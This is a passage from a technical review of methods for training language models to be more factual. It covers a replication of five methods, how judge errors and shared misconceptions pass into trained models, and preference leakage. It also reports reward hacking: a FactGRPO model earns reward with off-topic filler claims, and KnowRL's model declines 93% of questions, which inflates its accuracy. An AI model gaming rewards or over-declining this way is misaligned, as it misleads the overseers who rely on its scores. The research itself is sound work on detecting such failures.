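| FactGRPO | Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH | Precision added by PPO | +1.20 | +0.33 |

Amatya and colleagues count FLAME's biography result as reproduced because their score of 54.2 is higher than the published 47.9. But all their models scored higher than the originals, including the one that only imitated human answers (53.9, against a published 44.7). FLAME's advantage over standard training shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, and its advantage over imitation shrank from 3.2 to 0.3. On the third set of questions, where Lin and colleagues reported a gain of 6.0 points, FLAME did slightly worse than standard training in the replication.

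FLAME reported no loss of helpfulness, but the replication did not reproduce this result. The replicators had to replace the unreleased reward models and a retired GPT-4 judge, and they suspect that the reward models contributed to the low win rate. However, FLAME was already behind after the imitation stage, which doesn't use those reward models. At that point it won 19.3% of comparisons with the standard model, while ordinary imitation won 26.1%. The replicators' data for this stage also lacked the original's examples of judging answers, which may partly explain the low win rate.

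FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting point, Llama 3 8B, over 190 prompts (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2). It made about as many claims in total, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The replicators scored both models in a single session because scoring one model twice had given scores 1.5 points apart. When they trained Gemma 2B themselves, it got worse, but they had left out the general preference data. The original researchers had also found a slight loss without those data, so this run confirms that finding more than it contradicts the method.

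KnowRL's released model shows how misleading accuracy on attempted questions can be. On 500 SimpleQA questions, this accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, a larger gain than the published one. But the share of questions the model declined also rose, from 10% to 93%. It attempted only 35 questions and answered two correctly, down from nine.

Training KnowRL from scratch was sensitive to the learning rate and the supervised stage. The released code sets a learning rate ten times the one in the paper. Models trained at this rate, or without the supervised stage, ended up declining to answer 97% to 100% of the training questions. With the paper's learning rate and the supervised stage, the model declined only 0.2%, though its reward settled at about −0.64, well below the published −0.1. The code also dropped a formatting tag before checking the model's reasoning, which cut the number of facts extracted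 per response from 11.8 to 5.3. Fixing this did not stop models from declining nearly every question.

The FactGRPO run used 400 training steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original. Precision rose by roughly a tenth of the published gain. The number of supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on Alpaca-Fact, whereas the original method had increased it. The average reward hardly changed during the run, so the model had barely begun to learn the rewarded behaviour. Amatya and colleagues accept that this result is weak evidence of how the method performs at full length.

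For FAITH, the replicators trained four of the five stages, omitting the last, which corrects answers using retrieved documents. PPO improved precision on two of the four datasets. Its average gain was 0.33 points, compared with 1.20 in the original without the last stage and about ten for the full published system. The estimator of what the model knows was informative, since the model was right more than twice as often on questions classified as known as on those classified as unknown. But the model almost never declined a question, although the estimator classified 17% to 56% of questions as unknown, depending on the dataset.

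The replicators wrote to the teams behind all five papers about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied when the replication appeared. They supplied the training data for the missing stage and confirmed that that stage's configuration for Llama 3 was lost.

### One model and one test

For the common test, Amatya and colleagues used every method to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and kept the original weights fixed. GPT-4o graded the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA and 817 TruthfulQA questions. VeriScore checked the claims in 495 biographies and 253 answers to Alpaca-Fact prompts. A second version of the score gives credit for a supported claim only if a language model judges that it addresses the prompt.

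| Model | SimpleQA: correct / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA correct | Biographies: supported / all claims | Biographies, F1@20, relevant claims | Alpaca-Fact, F1@19, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 / 154 / 812 | 41.6% | 12.0 / 27.6 | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 32 / 117 / 851 | 42.4% | 10.6 / 23.5 | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 32 / 155 / 813 | 43.5% | 11.7 / 27.1 | 0.326 | 0.478 |
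| KnowRL | 32 / 146 / 822 | 40.3% | 11.3 / 29.8 | 0.291 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 52 / 534 / 414 | 23.1% | 10.1 / 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 49 / 951 / 0 | 17.0% | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.036 | 0.012 |

FLAME and FactAlign score close to the untrained model in almost every column. So does KnowRL on the short questions, but it writes longer biographies with more unsupported claims, and its precision on them falls significantly, from 35.1% to 28.1%.

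On SimpleQA, FactGRPO gave 18 more correct answers but also 380 more wrong ones, because it declined far fewer questions. On TruthfulQA, it lost 18 points and FAITH lost 25. Both losses were already present after each method's supervised stage, so reinforcement learning did not cause them.

FAITH's precision on biographies was one of two long-form results that were significantly better than the untrained model's. It was 37.2% when only relevant claims earned credit, against 28.3% for the untrained model. FAITH was trained on short question-and-answer data, and its average biography was three words long. If it describes Yo-Yo Ma as an "American cellist" and VeriScore counts this as one supported claim, the answer's precision is 100%, but its F1@20 is only 2/21, or about 0.10. Many of FAITH's answers contained no claims, and VeriScore gives such answers a precision of zero. Leaving them out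 would raise FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact from 10.1% to 78.1%.

FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's when only relevant claims counted, with slightly higher precision and slightly lower recall. The gain is not robust, because it becomes statistically insignificant when $K$ rises from 20 to 23, the median after adding this model to the pool. The reward probably did not produce the gain, because on the ordinary score, which also credits irrelevant claims, the model rose from 0.370 before training to 0.394 after the supervised stage, then fell to 0.383 after reinforcement learning.

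### What the rewards paid for

FactGRPO's reward counts supported claims, and its relevance term adds at most 0.1. A model can therefore earn nearly the full reward without answering the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and soil. These claims earned 0.93 on the precision term and nothing for relevance. For Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead and earned 0.67.

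Both examples come from a first run in which the replicators mistakenly left the relevance term out of the reward. They repeated the training with the full reward, but the results hardly changed. In the second run's biographies, the reward still tended to rise with the number of filler claims.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. They show convincingly that filler claims raise the reward, but there is less evidence that training made the model write more of them. Filler claims occurred in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of a range that reached 46% for other methods. Subtracting relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives about 1.1 filler claims per biography for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO has more filler claims than the untrained model, 4.4 compared with 4.0. The model might exploit the flaw more with longer training,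 but this run was too short to tell.

KnowRL's reward fails on long answers for a different reason. It checks facts by looking up a Wikipedia page by title, but open-ended questions don't come with a title to look up. It also requires formatting tags that the model never wrote on these prompts. The only remaining signal was the verdict on the final answer.

FAITH's reward model learned to accept any answer that contains the stored answer or is part of it. The replicators describe this as a reward for brevity, but their measurements suggest that the supervised stage shortened the outputs. The average biography had already shrunk from 274 words to three before PPO began, and stayed there afterwards.

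The researchers also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. The rewards ranked the answers differently, though they should roughly agree on which are best if they all measure factuality. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers far higher than the others, but only because the other models' answers lacked the required format and received −1. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards both scored FLAME's answers higher than the untrained model's, but results on none of the four datasets confirmed this difference.

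### Offline and on-policy training compared

Amatya and colleagues found that neither the offline methods, FLAME and FactAlign, nor the three on-policy methods did better than the untrained model overall, and they conclude that the choice between offline and on-policy methods matters little. When they compared each finished model with the same model after its supervised stage, accuracy on short questions had changed by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. FactGRPO's reinforcement stage did change individual TruthfulQA answers, but it corrected 38 wrong answers and made 42 correct ones wrong.

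This comparison is weak evidence about the two kinds of training, because neither had much effect in these runs. The replicators suggest that the supervised stage sets the length and format of the answers, leaving later training little to change. But short training with small adapters would also produce this pattern.

### How far to trust the scores

Changes in the scoring often had larger effects than changes in the training. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. FactGRPO's precision had been slightly below the untrained model's, but was significantly above it when scored against Wikipedia. So the finding that FactGRPO did not improve precision depends partly on the choice of evidence.

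The claim budget $K$ similarly affects the measured score. The untrained model's F1 on the same biographies was 0.442 with $K=5$ and 0.331 with $K=29$. On TruthfulQA, replacing GPT-4o with an open judge model changed up to a third of the labels for a method's answers and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. FactGRPO and FAITH showed large losses under both judges.

To check VeriScore's verdicts, two of the authors independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Where the two gave the same label, VeriScore agreed with them 84% of the time. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. These figures leave out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the harder ones. The annotators agreed with each other on only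 78% of claims, and each agreed with VeriScore on 75% to 80%.

A scorer with these error rates underestimates both precision and improvement. At the audited rates, VeriScore accepts about 65% of supported claims and 3% of unsupported ones. If it accepts 40% of the claims in an answer, the evidence supports about 60% of the claims in that answer. A real gain of ten points in precision would appear as about six. That could hide a small improvement in the common test, but not one as large as FactGRPO's published gain of 21 points on biographies.

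The relevance labels have the same weakness. Annotators agreed with the language model on 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but on only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant. The second version of the score therefore penalises many relevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for models that wrote long answers, but the true effect is probably smaller.

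### What the replication can rule out

The common test had enough prompts to detect a difference of 0.017 in F1, so it would very likely have revealed gains of the size the original papers claim. The main doubt is whether the methods had a fair chance to produce them. Training all five methods for this test took about 140 GPU hours, while retraining FLAME alone in its original set-up took 547. Each method was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with another random seed. All results from the common test come from one 8-billion-parameter model and English prompts.

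For FLAME, the common test also departed from the method's central idea of training a model on its own answers. The replicators instead trained Llama 3.1 8B on human answers and on answers that Llama 2 70B had written for the earlier reproduction. Their baseline was a model that Meta had already tuned extensively, whereas Lin and colleagues compared FLAME with standard training from the same pretrained model.

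In the replication, the released KnowRL model gave fewer correct answers, so KnowRL's SimpleQA score should not be read as a gain in correct answers. The replication also shows that developers should not expect a clear gain from applying these methods to a modern instruction-tuned model with small adapters and short training. It does not show whether FactGRPO works at its full training length, and it did not test FactTune or the binary retrieval-augmented reward.

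### Results from other implementations

Some evidence on the untested methods comes from researchers who ran them as baselines for their own methods. These runs are less informative than a dedicated replication because researchers have less reason to tune a competing method carefully.

When Gu and colleagues applied FactTune to Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the common test, its score on biographies rose by almost eight points. On questions similar to those used in training, FactTune raised the share of sentences that ANAH-v2 labelled correct from 49.2% to 56.8%, and the FActScore from 19.4% to 22.7%. These gains are much smaller than those in the original FactTune experiments, but they show that another team could obtain an improvement.

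Two teams tested a claim-counting reward and got different results. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with VeriScore as the reward, and the share of unsupported claims in its biographies fell from 76.2% to 51.7%. For Qwen3 4B, the average share across two sets of long answers fell from 66.2% to 46.9%. This version, apparently without a relevance term, did badly on AlpacaEval.

*Only Say What You Know* describes its reward as including a relevance term, and reports changes in average precision of −2.0 to +2.2 points across five models. For Llama 3.1 8B, precision barely changed, from 62.9% to 63.0%, while recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. The F1 gain of about 6.5 points mentioned earlier therefore came from more supported claims per answer, and unsupported claims rose roughly in proportion. The binary reward had a similar effect on this model, with precision at 62.6% and recall at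 81.0%. On Qwen3 8B, the binary reward raised precision by 2.4 points and lowered recall by 3.2, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a large drop in unsupported claims for the same model. The two studies used different training prompts and test sets, and neither explains the disagreement.

Sun (2026) found a similar loss of published gains when re-testing another family of methods. The study covered 15 methods for making models more truthful, including several that adjust the choice of tokens while a model writes, across five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier papers had reported gains of 10 to 30 points on TruthfulQA for models without instruction tuning. In Sun's tests, modern instruction-tuned models already scored between 61% and 76%, and no method that works on individual tokens significantly improved their scores on the full set of 817 questions.

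## Errors passed from the judge to the trained model

Every method in the replication trains the model on a judge's verdicts, some of which are wrong. The harm these mistakes do depends more on whether they follow a pattern than on how many there are.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect verifiers, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Random errors slow training down, while systematic errors change what the model learns. For example, a judge makes random errors if it picks the wrong answer in 10% of comparisons for no discernible reason and might get the same pair right next time. A judge that is right about everything except Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, which it has learned as New York, makes a systematic error because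 it rejects "Paris" every time.

### Random errors

If a judge flips the correct label with a probability $e$ below 1/2, the better answer still wins most comparisons. Count a correct label as +1 and a flipped one as −1. The average label is then $(1-e)-e=1-2e$, which is 0.8 at an error rate of 10% and 0.4 at 30%. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of pairs, so training needs roughly

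$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many pairs to make up for the weaker signal. That is about 1.6 times as many at 10% error and 6.3 times as many at 30%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived this factor for a corrected version of DPO. Their proof assumes a simplified type of model and a flip rate that is known and the same for every pair.

For a judge that marks single answers right or wrong, *Checking the Checkers* gives the corresponding factor as 1 minus the share of wrong answers the judge accepts minus the share of right answers it rejects. A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones therefore halves the signal. A uniform tendency to accept wrong answers does no further harm in GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

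The corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues removes the effect of random flips on average. Let $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ be the DPO loss with the label as given, and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ the loss with the two answers swapped:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)-e\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

At a flip rate of 30%, the loss on the given label gets a weight of 1.75 and the loss on the swapped label a weight of −0.75. When 70% of the labels are correct, the unwanted terms cancel over many pairs and leave the loss that clean labels would have produced. An older correction, conservative DPO, adds the swapped term instead of subtracting it, which amounts to training on soft labels of 0.7 and 0.3. This makes the model less confident but doesn't remove the bias.

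To test the correction, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. Under the formula, this flip rate requires 25 times as much data, so 10,000 pairs were probably far more than such an easy task needed. The correction helps less on harder data. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that both corrections slowed the decline on safety preferences, but results still got noticeably worse as the share of flipped labels rose to 30%. Neither experiment involved factual questions.

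### Systematic errors

The KL-penalised objective shows what happens when the judge is consistently wrong. In its exact solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose a model gives Ma's birthplace as Paris 30% of the time and as New York 70% of the time. The judge gives a reward of 1 to the answer it has learned and 0 to the other. With $\beta=0.5$, the rewarded answer is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.39. If the judge has learned the truth, the probability of "Paris" becomes

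$$\frac{0.30\times 7.39}{0.30\times 7.39+0.70}\approx 0.76$$

If the judge has learned the falsehood, the probability of "New York" becomes

$$\frac{0.70\times 7.39}{0.70\times 7.39+0.30}\approx 0.95$$

The next table gives the resulting probability of the true answer for these two judges and for a third, which swaps the rewards at random 30% of the time. The third judge's rewards average 0.7 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "New York".

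| Judge | "Paris" with $\beta=0.5$ | "Paris" with $\beta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 76% | 98% |
| Wrong at random, 30% of the time | 49% | 76% |
| Always wrong on this question | 5% | 0.3% |

A developer can recover the signal lost to random errors by collecting more labels and lowering the KL penalty. Both steps make the result worse when the error is systematic, because more labels bring the model closer to the solution in the bottom row, and a lower penalty moves that solution further from the truth.

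The corrected loss would also increase the harm from consistently wrong labels, because it adds $e/(1-2e)$ to each pair's usual DPO weight, which starts at 0.5 and then shrinks. At an assumed flip rate $e$ of 30%, the addition is 0.75, so a consistently wrong label starts with two and a half times its usual weight, and its weight never falls below 0.75. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) derives a loss in which the flip probability varies from example to example, which is closer to how judges err. But if a judge gives the same wrong label every time, its labels look just like those of a judge that is consistently right, and distinguishing the two requires outside information.

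*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied systematic verifier errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used to train models for mathematics and programming. When the verifier consistently gave the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property, training slowed, stopped improving early or collapsed, depending on the type of error. A verifier's overall error rate therefore can't predict the outcome. When a model learns to trigger the verifier's errors, this is called reward hacking.

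### Mistakes that models share

In the birthplace example, the trained model already gave the false answer most of the time. Suppose instead that the judge has learned that Ma plays the violin, while the trained model only writes "cello" or "flute". The judge rejects both answers, so the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. When both models share a misconception, the judge rewards the false answer over the true one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward from AI feedback inherits the judge's blind spots. How much this matters for facts depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

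Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice knowledge questions. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

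Some of this agreement would occur even without shared training data, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The cause hardly matters for training. If the judge is wrong on a third of the questions that the trained model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it accepts a fifth of the trained model's wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues then used several strong models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had itself got wrong. A stronger judge used to train a weaker model therefore overestimates that model's accuracy.

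Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without a reference solution. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so the measure counts only agreement beyond chance:

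$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{chance}}}{1-c_{\text{chance}}}$$

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this could be because good models tend to resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% right compared with 41%.

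Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. A stronger judge makes fewer errors, but if the trained model is also strong, it shares a larger proportion of them.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined false references in Rust code written by several models, an example closer to open-ended factual writing. Of the modules that didn't exist, 55% appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items. The paper suggests that gaps in the pretraining data lead different models to the same confusions. A judge that relies on memory might well accept such a module, but one that checks the package registry would not.

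Even when the two models share errors, training does not always pass them on. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, on 15 language tasks. They looked at test questions that the smaller model got wrong but the larger model could answer after training on correct labels. When trained only on the smaller model's labels, the larger model still got 72% of these right, so its own knowledge often outweighed the errors in its labels. Gains were larger when the two models made different mistakes (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). However, these labels were answers rather than preferences, and the labeller was the weaker model. A weak model trained on a stronger model's judgements has less knowledge of its own to outweigh a wrong label.

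### More judges, different judges and human checks

A judge from another model family is an easy precaution with a limited effect. On the Hugging Face questions, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Typical models that shared neither still agreed on wrong answers about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance.

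A panel of judges has the same weakness. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula puts their value at

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of nine judges at 2.0 to 2.4 votes and reports that the best single judge did better than the panel, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of judge from other vendors. The two kinds made many of the same errors in rubric-based grading, and combining them gained little. Some of these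 errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters. These three papers concern judging in general, so the correlation could be higher or lower for fact-checking.

A developer might ask a person to decide only when two judges disagree. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of claims, with an error correlation of 0.21. They disagree on about 25% of claims, and both are wrong on about 7%. If people resolve every disagreement correctly, checking a quarter of the claims reduces the error rate from 20% to 7%. But about one in ten of the verdicts the judges agree on is still wrong, and these shared errors are the ones training is most likely to pass on.

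People therefore also need to check a random sample of the claims on which the judges agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. Statistical corrections can't fully replace this checking. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

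### Preference leakage

A judge can also pass on its preferences to the trained model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on data that their later judge helped to create. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained models against each other.

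The leakage score measures how much a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own answers. Suppose GPT-4o gives the model trained on its answers a win rate of 60%, and Gemini gives the same model 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of the two. The score is the average of this excess for the two judges, each rating the model trained on its own answers. For Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama.

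The score depended on how closely the judge was related to the source of the data and on the type of training. The figures below are for Mistral 7B with GPT-4o and Gemini or related models.

| Relation to the judge, and training | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model, imitation | 23.6% |
| Same family and series, imitation | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, imitation | 2.8% |
| Same model, DPO on its preferences | 5.2% |

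In the last row, the setup closest to RLAIF, GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between two answers to each prompt. This passed far less of the judge's preferences to the trained model than imitation did.

The experiments measured preference and style, not factual errors. Leakage was lowest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. In a test judged by a newer Gemini, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning. Preference leakage therefore mostly threatens the evaluation. A model can appear to improve because its answers now suit the judge, which is a reason to test it with an unrelated judge. If none is available, calibration against human labels can help. It reduced a related measure of bias in GPT-4's judgements from 17.8 to 7.3, while asking the judge to avoid bias did not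 help.

### Flaws copied from a teacher

Imitation gives a model more opportunity to copy errors, because the training text contains the teacher's mistakes. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can get closer to its teacher while moving further from what the teacher was meant to represent.

Researchers used a 3-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for the truth. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a smaller model with 250 million were both first trained on article summaries written by the stand-in. The smaller model was then trained to match the teacher's token probabilities on 200,000 prompts. With a fixed set of teacher answers and 50 passes through the data, the smaller model kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the stand-in first fell and then rose, an effect the researchers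 call teacher hacking.

The smaller model didn't overfit to the fixed dataset when it or the teacher wrote new answers during training, or when training stopped after one to three passes. More varied prompts and several answers per prompt also reduced overfitting. The experiment measured distances between probability distributions, not factual errors. New answers prevent a model from overfitting to the peculiarities of a fixed dataset, but they don't correct the teacher. If the teacher has learned the wrong birthplace for someone, a model that matches it perfectly will repeat the error.

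*ErrOPD* (2026) tested whether a planted falsehood would pass from a teacher to a smaller model. The teacher learned to replace the seventh product ID in a list with an invented one, and did so in 18.5% of its samples. The smaller model wrote its own lists and learned from the teacher's token probabilities. With one common loss, it learned to depart from the real ID but did not learn the teacher's invented string in the short training run. The choice of loss affected whether planted errors passed on at all. This resembles Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a tendency more readily than the facts themselves. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that a teacher's overconfidence also passed to the models that imitated it, and that the resulting inventions were most common in questions that required recalling facts.

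These studies all concern imitation. They suggest that a model can learn a habit of asserting things without learning any particular false belief, but they don't show how often training on a judge's verdicts has this effect.

### When the evidence is wrong or missing

Retrieval is the most direct remedy for misconceptions that both models have learned, because a judge that reads evidence depends less on its own memory. But retrieval helps only if the judge follows the evidence, and the judge didn't do so for the false claim about Samuel Oboh. Retrieval also introduces two kinds of systematic error that come from the evidence.

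Some errors come from the source the judge checks against. If an encyclopedia article gives the wrong birthplace, the judge rewards that birthplace every time and penalises every correct answer. The trained model may well have read the same article in pretraining, so it may start out preferring the false answer, as in the calculation with New York. Searching the whole web helps only if other pages have independent information, since pages that copied the article repeat its mistake. Original records are better evidence because they don't depend on the article, but they are harder to search.

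The judge's other error is to reject true claims that are poorly documented. Suppose a model is writing about a little-known painter, and has an 80% chance of being right about her birthplace and also about a stage set she designed for a local theatre. The judge finds support for 90% of true claims like the birthplace, but only 40% of true claims like the stage set. If the judge never accepts a false claim, it has a 72% chance of accepting the birthplace and a 32% chance of accepting the stage set. If FactGRPO's precision term is currently 0.6 for an answer, mentioning the birthplace raises it on average and mentioning the stage set lowers it, even though both claims are equally likely to be true.

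Over many such answers, training may push a model towards well-documented subjects and away from true details that few pages mention. This is an inference from how the reward works, and no experiment described here tested it. The effect would come mainly from differences between answers to the same prompt. If the judge rejected all claims about the painter equally often, every answer in a GRPO group would lose a similar share of its reward, and their ranking would stay much the same.

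A reward for abstention could extend the effect to whole questions. If this judge supplied the verdicts for TruthRL, whose threshold is 50%, the model would earn more reward by declining a question about the stage set, even though it would answer correctly 80% of the time.

Two possible remedies are to use the binary retrieval-augmented reward or to leave claims without evidence out of the score. Both avoid penalizing true claims that nobody has documented, but they also leave undocumented false claims unpenalized. A developer could instead have people research a sample of the rejected claims, weighted toward obscure subjects. This would show how often the judge mistakes missing evidence for error, and whether it does so much more often on some subjects than on others.

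## Reward hacking: higher scores without more accurate answers

A judge that has learned the wrong birthplace for Yo-Yo Ma makes the same mistake before and after training, and the trained model may learn it too. Reward hacking depends more on the training itself, which can take wrong answers that the judge accepts from rare to typical. When this happens, the judge's error rate before training is a poor predictor of its error rate afterwards, even though the judge has not changed.

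The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows how this can happen. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are correct, and the judge gives them a reward of 0.8. Another 10% are wrong but get a reward of 1 because they contain an invented detail, such as an exact date. The other 50% are plainly wrong and get 0. A lower $\beta$ lets the model move further from the frozen copy.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Average reward | Correct answers |
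|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.42 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.59 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 7% |

The reward rises in every row, but accuracy peaks and then falls below its starting value. At first, training mostly removes plainly wrong answers, so correct ones become more common. Once the plainly wrong answers are nearly gone, training favors answers with the invented detail over correct ones, because the judge scores them slightly higher. A developer who sees only the reward can't tell when accuracy began to fall.

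### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score $J$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the developer wants, $B$ is the judge's bias towards certain features of an answer, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Noise largely averages out over many answers, but a model can raise $B$ by changing how it writes. The researchers define reward hacking as a period of training in which average $B$ rises while average $r_{\text{true}}$ stays the same or falls. In the example above, only the later part of the decline in $\beta$ meets this definition, although impressive wrong answers become more common from the start.

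What counts as reward hacking also depends on what the developer wants. Cutting a biography to one safe sentence is an improvement if the only goal is factual precision, but it is reward hacking if the biography should also tell the reader something useful.

The true quality of an answer normally can't be observed, so the researchers built a training environment with a known bias. One judge scored answers normally. A second judge checked for a chosen feature, such as particular words or the model's praise for its own answer, and added a bonus of 0.5 when it found it. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the trained model was Qwen3 4B. The experiments covered four biases on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions, and hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training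 without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

On the instruction-following task, the model began exploiting the bonus for particular words at around step 116, but did not begin exploiting the bonus for self-praise until around step 478. Early in training, answers with the rewarded words were slightly more likely than other answers to complete the task, while self-praising answers were less likely to. The researchers suggest that ordinary learning makes features that accompany good answers more common, so the model finds a bonus for those features sooner. In factual writing, exact names and dates probably accompany good answers too, so a model may learn early to exploit a judge that gives them too much credit, though this experiment did not test factual claims.

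### Overoptimisation before language-model judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same gap with trained reward models. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label the training data for a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised answers against the proxy and tracked both scores. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined.

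*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives a formula for this curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The gain disappears completely at $d=e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far. In terms of KL divergence, a model that has moved about 7.4 times as far as the best stopping point is no better than when it started.

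Using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, the 2024 paper found that the formula also fits DPO and related methods. Offline training is therefore also vulnerable to reward hacking, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. These experiments show the shape of the curve, but not where factual accuracy would peak with a current judge, because they date from before 2025 and measured general quality.

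### What factuality scores leave out

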